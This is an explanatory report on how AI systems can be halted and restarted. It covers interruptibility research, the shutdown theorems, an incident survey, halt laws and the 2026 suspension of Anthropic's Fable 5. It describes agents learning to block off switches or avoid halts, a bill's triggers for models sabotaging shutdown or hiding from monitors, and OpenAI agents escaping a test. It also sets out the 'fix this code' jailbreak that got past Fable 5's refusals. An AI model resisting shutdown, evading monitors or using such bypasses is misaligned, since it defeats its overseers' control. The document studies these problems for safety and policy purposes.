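Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 an hour for carrying and 6 for sorting. If rain interrupts half of the carrying, the average reward for carrying falls to 5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort, which nobody intended. In a worse case, a robot might learn to block access to its off switch because doing so raises its reward.

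Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to have the agent learn as if no interruption would ever happen. Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already come close. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best that could follow it, so a forced halt afterwards doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses what actually followed, including halts, so the agent learns to avoid halts. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as the agent still gets enough uninterrupted practice, and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too.

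The result doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers commonly train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what actually happened. If the retailer's provider trained a model on records of the refund agent and scored every halted case as a failure, the model could learn to avoid whatever tends to set off the circuit breaker, including honest descriptions of odd cases. Leaving halted cases out of the training data would prevent this, but would also discard the clearest examples of bad refunds.

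Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee is also about what an agent learns from being interrupted. An agent that has never been halted could still work out from general knowledge that a halt would stop it from finishing its task.

### The shutdown theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says a designer would want an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that these properties are hard to combine. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Patience makes an agent useful for long projects but worsens the problem, because a patient agent will give up more now to control what happens later.

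One of the conditions is that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the refund agent is exactly indifferent between halting at noon and running until six. If running through the afternoon would satisfy one more customer, the agent will prefer to run until six and will have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. One fewer satisfied customer would give it a reason to get the button pressed. Almost any change to one of the outcomes will end the agent's indifference in this way.

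Thornley's own reply is to give up completeness. People often have no preference between two options without being exactly indifferent. Someone torn between a career in music and one in medicine will probably still be torn if the medical salary rises by $100. An agent could lack a preference in the same way between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. Whether shutdown came at noon or at six, it would prefer doing better to doing worse before then. But it would have no preference between the two shutdown times, so one more customer in the afternoon wouldn't give it a reason to touch the button.

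Some evidence suggests that training can produce this pattern. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, and reduced the reward when an agent repeatedly chose runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins effectively. However, a language model with access to a payment service operates in a much more complex setting than a grid world, and a pattern that holds in training may not hold in an unfamiliar situation.

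Even if it did hold, an agent indifferent to its shutdown button would have no reason to keep it working. Suppose the refund agent is told to clear unused files from a server, and one of them is the program that revokes the agent's password. The agent might delete the file because nothing had used it for months. The retailer should keep that program where the agent can't change it, and the nightly test would reveal by morning if it was missing.

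## Deciding who may order a stop

A stop that passes every test still depends on someone who is allowed and willing to use it. Perez examined how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Most of the systems in the database kept running.

### What stopped harmful systems

Perez used the May 2026 version of the database, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models coded each incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Where they disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered beforehand.

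He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. These were the causes of the other 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government body | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud host | 34 | 14% |
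| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The built-in cutoff, the literal "kill switch", was the rarest kind of stop. A more typical case was Microsoft's decision in 2016 to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist messages.

Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

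COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is one of the 506. It would have been easy to turn off, and critics had documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges let it continue and nobody else was responsible for withdrawing it. One of the 126 is a security robot that ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre in 2016, when nobody had yet built a sensing system good enough to stop it in time.

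The balance depends heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Any harm caused by an agent | 5 | 30 |

The last row overlaps with the others. Agents were also stopped more often than simpler tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%, though Perez can't tell whether the agents were more dangerous or people were just warier of them.

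"Missing authority" usually means that nobody could make an unwilling company stop its system. The company itself can nearly always switch off its own product.

### How far to trust the figures

The two models often disagreed. In 80% of the incidents they gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, and in 60% they gave the same answer about whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because "no stop" was often the right answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

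The database also contains only what people reported. A stop that works before anyone is hurt seldom makes the news, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often harmful systems go unstopped. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts, but the shopping centre's decision to dock its robots a few days after the collision does not.

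The most serious weakness is how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. His rule counted all such cases as missing authority, because he thinks the main gap is the lack of a legal duty to remove the material. But he also accepts that no technology can reliably screen for it, so these cases could equally count as missing technology. Both models' explanations cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases counted as missing authority. If those 249 were counted as missing technology instead, authority would be missing in 41% of the 632 cases rather than 80%.

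The finding that most harmful systems kept running is therefore much better supported than the finding that authority was the main thing missing. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% involved systems that kept running. The reversal for physical harm and agents doesn't depend much on the deepfake rule, but it is based on small numbers of incidents, and Perez didn't plan that comparison in advance.

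### The people inside the company

The operator on duty is usually the first person able to act. Railways have given such people the power to stop trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers carried small explosive charges they could clip to the rail. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, whoever had put it there.

But an operator may misread the evidence. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed rising pressure. Staff thought the cause was a familiar problem with condensed water, but it was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. California's refinery rules divide the power to stop work so that they don't rely equally on everyone's judgement. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order one.

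A right to recommend a stop does little good if nobody responds. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, and when they saw no response, about thirteen climbed out onto the track. If the retailer lets its clerks report bad refunds but not halt payments, it should tell them its decision within minutes.

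A named safety officer would know more than most clerks, and everyone would know whom to call. However, one person working 40 hours a week is on duty for only 24% of the week, so the officer needs deputies with the same powers. The officer also works for the company that loses money from a halt. California and Connecticut now forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but these laws don't give staff the power to halt anything.

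A committee of the board can overrule the chief executive, which a safety officer normally can't. In September 2026, six companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that recommends such a committee, along with internal controls, an internal team and an outside auditor, but doesn't mention halting a system. A board committee suits decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether to release a model or keep it withdrawn. It is too slow for an emergency and gets most of its information from management. California and Connecticut require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send their directors a quarterly summary, which gives the board a second, though slow, source of information.

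### What a customer can put in its contract

The deployer often sees a fault before the provider does. A hospital or bank encounters a model's mistakes in its daily work and can stop using the model without asking anyone, but this protects only its own patients or customers. Perez adds that deployers can't inspect the models they rent, whereas an airline can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge an aircraft maker.

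A contract can give the deployer a stronger position. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in the National Law Review's *AI Circuit Breakers in Legal Contracts* (2025), recommends clauses that let the customer, the provider or both interrupt an AI system in defined circumstances. It argues that ordinary rights to suspend or end a service leave too much unclear when an AI system misbehaves. The firm lists six points to settle, which the retailer could handle like this:

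| Point to settle | What the retailer might agree with its provider |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Ten flags in ten minutes, or two similar reports from clerks within an hour |
| Powers | The retailer may suspend the agent at once, and the provider must restore the previous model within 24 hours if asked |
| Repair | The provider finds and fixes the fault at its own expense if its update caused it |
| Fees | The retailer pays nothing during the suspension unless its own program was at fault |
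| Restart | The agent must first pass tests that both sides have agreed |
| Liability | The provider pays for wrong refunds that its faulty model causes after the retailer reports the fault |

The retailer can revoke the agent's password without the provider's permission. But if the retailer has promised to send the provider a minimum number of cases each month, a long suspension might break that promise, and a manager who is unsure whether it would may hesitate to suspend the agent. The provider's duty to restore the previous model matters even more, because the retailer can't do that itself.

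The provider may also want a right to suspend the service, for example if someone is using the agent to attack its systems. The retailer should ask for as much notice as the danger allows, because 1,200 customers an hour would then need a clerk. People outside the contract, such as a customer whose refund went to a stranger, can't invoke the clause. A small retailer may have to accept whatever terms a large provider offers.

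### Regulators, courts and cloud hosts

Regulators can act against a company's wishes, some without going to court first. On 13 March 2019, days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred the aircraft from American airspace on preliminary evidence. Its order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, so that the stop itself wouldn't endanger anyone.

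Other regulators have much less power. American workplace inspectors who find an imminent danger can warn the employer and the workers, but only a court can close the site. The environmental regulator has more power under the Clean Air Act. It normally has to sue, but when there is no time for that, it can issue its own order for up to 60 days.

Regulators also depend on evidence from the companies they regulate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photographs without proper consent. As proof of deletion, the order required only the company's own sworn statement. Copying a model takes so little time that an outsider would struggle to check whether any copies remained.

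A court is more independent of the company and the government, and has to give reasons. But it can order a stop only after someone has recognised the harm, found a lawyer and proved a case. When an Australian court set aside a debt raised by the government's automated "robodebt" system in 2019, the government had already stopped using the method. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's study, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights, and 13 on private claims, such as breach of contract.

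Legislators can let victims act without waiting for someone else to order a stop. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a person depicted in a non-consensual intimate image can demand that a platform remove it within 48 hours. This stops the spread of one image, but the AI system that made it can keep running.

The cloud host can stop an agent when its operator is unwilling, unreachable or unknown. But the host sees little of what the agent is doing, and shutting down a server may interrupt other work. The largest hosts also sell their own AI models, so they might be deciding whether to cut off a competitor. Perez's survey found no law in force that covers halts at the servers, the processors or the power supply. He proposes giving regulators emergency powers to order such halts when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire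 after a short period unless the regulator showed again that it was necessary.

### European law

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Two are Chinese, two are Korean, and the others come from the EU, Vietnam and California. Only the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws apply to an AI system in operation. The rest apply to a service or to how someone uses it.

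The AI Act divides the power to stop among several parties:

| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which the provider must build | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | The provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that it has reason to think breaks the Act | December 2027 or August 2028 |
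| 26(5) | The deployer | Suspend its use of a high-risk system that may be dangerous even when used as instructed | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 79 | A national regulator | Order the company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and step in if it doesn't | August 2026 |
| 82 | A national regulator | Order measures against a high-risk system that is dangerous although it obeys the Act | August 2026 |
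| 83 | A national regulator | Restrict or recall a system with formal defects, such as missing documents | August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2026 |

The first three articles would also have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. The new *Article 113* postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The full list of dates in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone regulators' powers, so these began on 2 August 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October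 2026.

A regulator can already order a company to recall a dangerous hiring system, but until December 2027 the Act doesn't require that system to have a stop button or the employer to suspend it.

Even when all the articles apply, enforcement will be slow. Article 79 lets a regulator give the company up to 15 working days to act. An agent that makes 20 decisions a minute would make more than 600,000 in those three weeks. The regulator can set a shorter deadline, but it has no power to press the stop button that article 14 requires.

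Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend a system when it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions is dangerous, but the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find out what those instructions leave out. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system can also take on the provider's legal duties. The firm that trained the model and still runs it must then provide help and information, but the duty to withdraw the system falls on the deployer, which is less able to do so.

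Article 93 has the strongest enforcement. A provider that ignores the Commission can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korean law gives officials the most direct power to order a stop. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A developer, provider or user who receives the demand must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency because no agency is in charge and no law specifies which company should act first. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

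Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibilities more clearly than any other national law in Perez's survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the government, which can also order a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, the government can act before any incident if it decides they risk causing serious harm. That power lasts for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

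China's rules focus on content and services. Providers of generative AI must stop producing illegal content once they discover it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of chatbots that imitate human interaction must also limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and keep the records. If they refuse to correct a violation, regulators must order them to stop the service. Fines under these newer rules are capped at 200,000 yuan, even when someone's life or health is harmed, so for a large company the order to stop is the more serious penalty.

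### American reports and requests

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

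The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law empowers the receiving office to interrupt the model or requires the office to have staff who could judge whether to do so. An official who received an alarming report would have to persuade the company to act, find another law that authorizes an order, or ask a court for one.

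Under California's AI Transparency Act, if a customer modifies a licensed image generator so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but other customers can keep using the generator.

The federal government has relied partly on persuasion. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, over cybersecurity concerns. The company complied under protest and had released the model by 9 July. Perez writes that the delay rested only on voluntary agreements between developers and the government dating back to 2024, not on a legal order. An executive order signed that month provided for developers to give the government access to new models voluntarily before release, and expressly did not authorise requiring official approval.

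A request has some advantages over an order, because it needs no new law and the two sides can adjust it as they learn more. But it lacks the safeguards that usually come with an order. The government doesn't have to publish its evidence or set an end date, and the company has no decision to appeal. A company that depends on the government for contracts or permits may not feel free to refuse. A request would also fail if the developer said no.

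### Two proposals for a legal shutdown

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but it would not have given a public official the power to order a running model shut down. The shutdown would have covered the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use it and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability.

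The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill, would do that. Ted Lieu introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, with Nathaniel Moran as the only co-sponsor. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes Lieu as saying the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut such models down.

The bill would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It would cover companies that offered such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

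The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after deciding that one of four things had happened:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
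- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the Secretary could often act early. But the fourth is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a refund agent that approved doubtful claims because it had learned to seek good customer ratings.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". This could cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, and OpenAI could argue that the test was still running. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so its drafters had probably not considered this case.

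After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

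A company that applied on the last permitted day could therefore wait a week for an answer. If it earned $500 million a year from the model, a week offline would cost it about $9.6 million in revenue. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, so the company would have good reason to comply. But the maximum fine is the same for every company, so one earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose more revenue each day by complying than the maximum daily fine. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, which may be a stronger threat than the fine.

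The House sent the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity, and it had not become law by early October 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### One authority or several

A single public authority could build up expertise, and companies would know whose orders to obey. The United States currently has no such authority. The June executive order gives AI security tasks to five officials without putting any of them in charge, and the Commerce Department, which is not among them, ordered Fable 5 taken offline a week later. Each additional person who can order a stop also gives attackers another person to impersonate.

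Dividing the power to order a stop among parties that don't have to cooperate can be even worse. When the Conficker worm infected computers around the world starting in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. A participant later said the group couldn't force its members to do anything because they would leave.

The main argument for letting several authorities order a stop is that any one of them may be slow, mistaken or under political pressure. The FAA was the last of the world's major aviation regulators to ground the 737 MAX. China had done so two days earlier and Europe one day earlier, so passengers there didn't have to wait for the FAA, which had worked most closely with Boeing. Control of an authority is also more useful to a government that wants to punish a company or protect a friendly one if no other authority can order a stop.

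A public authority can also stop too much. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services sued, and a judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court overturned that ruling because his order had covered only the first moratorium.

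The second halt thus had much of the effect the court had tried to prevent. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A 2018 study by Amanda Hale, which Perez cites, puts the losses at about 60,000 jobs, though the oil spill itself must have contributed to the region's troubles.

The two cases differ in how widely the fault extended. Every 737 MAX had the same flawed flight-control design, so grounding all of them made sense, while the oil rigs differed in equipment and crew. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a dangerous fault in the weights can justify stopping that model everywhere. A fault in the retailer's own program justifies stopping only the retailer's agent. A fault in one developer's model is weak grounds for halting other developers' models, unless there is evidence that they share it.

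How many people must agree to a stop matters as much as how many may propose one. Suppose the retailer, its provider and a regulator each have a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous fault in time, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of wrongly wanting to halt a sound system. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of stopping a dangerous fault | Chance of a needless stop in a year |
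|---|---|---|
| One authority decides | 70% | 2% |
| Any one of the three can stop it | 97% | 5.9% |
| Two of the three must agree | 78% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 34% | Almost none |

Letting any of the three stop the system is the best rule when a missed fault would be much worse than a needless halt. If needless halts are also very harmful, any one of them could order a short halt that lapses unless a second confirms it within a day. That would catch 97% of the faults at first, and a single mistaken or politically motivated official couldn't keep a sound system offline for long. However, a halt on a real fault might lapse because nobody else recognised the fault in time.

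These figures also assume that the three have separate sources of evidence. In practice, the retailer and the regulator may both rely on the provider's tests. Suppose those tests miss the fault 20% of the time, and nobody acts when they do. When the tests do detect the fault, each of the three recognises it 87.5% of the time, so each still has a 70% chance of recognising it overall. But letting any one of them stop the system now catches only 80% of dangerous faults instead of 97%.

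Giving more authorities the power to order a stop adds little unless they can find things out for themselves. The AI Act tells deployers to report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the regulator, and Perez would have them tell both at the same time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but only voluntarily. Evaluators without the power to order a halt would still have to convince someone who has it.

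## Deciding when a halted system may return

Perez found that AI law gives almost no guidance on when a halted system may resume. Machine builders do have a rule, which separates releasing the stop from restarting the machine.

### Resetting a machine without starting it

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency stop standard known as ISO 13850, requires a stop to last until someone deliberately releases it by hand. Until then, start commands have no effect on the stopped machinery. Releasing the button must not start the machine, but only allow someone to start it with a separate command. Otherwise, a worker who released a button at one end of a production line could set the line moving while a colleague was reaching into it at the other end.

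According to IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, the standard also requires a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect the machinery and find out why someone pressed the button before releasing it. The hazard must also be gone, according to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, and designers can add extra reset devices where a person at the button can't see the whole area. When several people work inside a machine, IDEC suggests that each of them put a personal padlock on the pressed button and keep the key, so that the machine can't restart until the last of them has come out.

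The retailer stopped its refund agent by revoking the agent's password at the payment service, so restoring the password is the reset. If the agent's program has been retrying rejected payments all day, the reset will also restart payments at once, perhaps for refunds that the faulty update approved. The program should instead come back with no payments waiting and do nothing until someone tells it to begin.

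Before anyone gives that command, the retailer has five separate things to settle:

| Decision | For the refund agent | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause is known | An engineer can make the faulty version produce a wrong refund on demand, and can explain why | The fault comes back with the agent |
| The fix is made | The corrected version handles the same cases properly | The retailer restarts the same faulty agent |
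| Someone else has checked the fix | An engineer who worked on neither the update nor the fix repeats the tests | The tests cover only what the fixer thought of |
| A named person authorises the return | The finance manager signs | Everyone assumes that someone else decided |
| Use resumes in stages | The agent handles a small share of cases first | A mistake in any earlier step reaches every customer |

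People in a hurry skip some of these decisions. The employee who restarted the Maryland store's escalator didn't know why it had stopped. Waymo had a fix when its cars returned to freeways in July 2026, but they came off again in November because of similar incidents. A half-open circuit breaker skips to the last decision by letting one call through.

The cause of a fault in a language model can be hard to find. If last month's model never had the fault, the retailer could resume service with that model while its provider keeps looking for the cause in this month's.

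### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline and came back

The US government and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for any of the five decisions in June 2026, when the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
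| Thursday 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June | The Commerce Department forbids Anthropic to give foreign nationals either model without a licence, and Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| Monday 15 June | Talks end without an agreement |
| Tuesday 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 |
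| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat".

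At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. nobody could use Fable 5.

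The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controls on a model's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff only for Mythos 5 and didn't mention Fable 5, the model whose safeguards were in dispute. An order that halts a system should let the people repairing it keep working on it.

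### Two accounts of the evidence

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, has described the bypass. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some software with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where a program is weak.

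David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, defended the government's position the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks considered a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable plainly serious. He said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

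Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor flaws, all already known. It later tested weaker models on the same material and reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

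These were Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as its reviewer. About 100 security professionals then signed an open letter arguing that other models could do similar work. Many of them use such models to defend computer systems, so they had a stake in getting Fable 5 back as well as the expertise to judge it. The government published no tests of its own.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic tested what the bypass had produced, while the government seems to have worried about what another bypass might produce, because the underlying model was more capable. An administration official told Axios that other models were not threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This would explain why nobody restricted GPT-5.5 for finding the same flaws.

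Some evidence supported that worry. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's account, Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic could answer that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Amazon's report showed one narrow technique, so it could not settle how far a determined attacker would get.

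The bypass may not have been the only concern. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If that suspicion was part of the reason for the order, no patch to Fable 5's safeguards would have addressed it. So the two sides never publicly agreed on what Anthropic had to fix.

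### Whether the government had the power

The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had not previously applied one to every foreign national.

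Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, which concerns exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, is a strange basis for an order that also covered Canadians.

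The main dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks its model a question and receives an answer. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal framework, but he considered it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. He wrote that the model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Dangerous answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

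Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code, so it is hard to call this a release of the model. The government's best reply is that someone could ask the model a huge number of questions and train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay counters that an expert can sometimes work out the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

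Past practice also supports the sceptics. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to conclude that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it. Legion argued that no statute supported the order and that Congress would have to authorise such a power clearly, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, records in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after access returned.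 Anthropic had therefore negotiated the return of access without knowing whether the order was lawful, and the government can still try the same method on another model.

### What Anthropic agreed to, and who judged it

The technical condition was the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms. Anthropic also made promises about future models:

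- Government testers will get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing for government tests.
- It will work with other companies and the government on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

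In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave three reasons for lifting the restrictions: Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

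Lutnick authorised the return, but it is much harder to say what standard he applied. He announced that his department had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their reaching the wrong hands, but he published no threshold or test results. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

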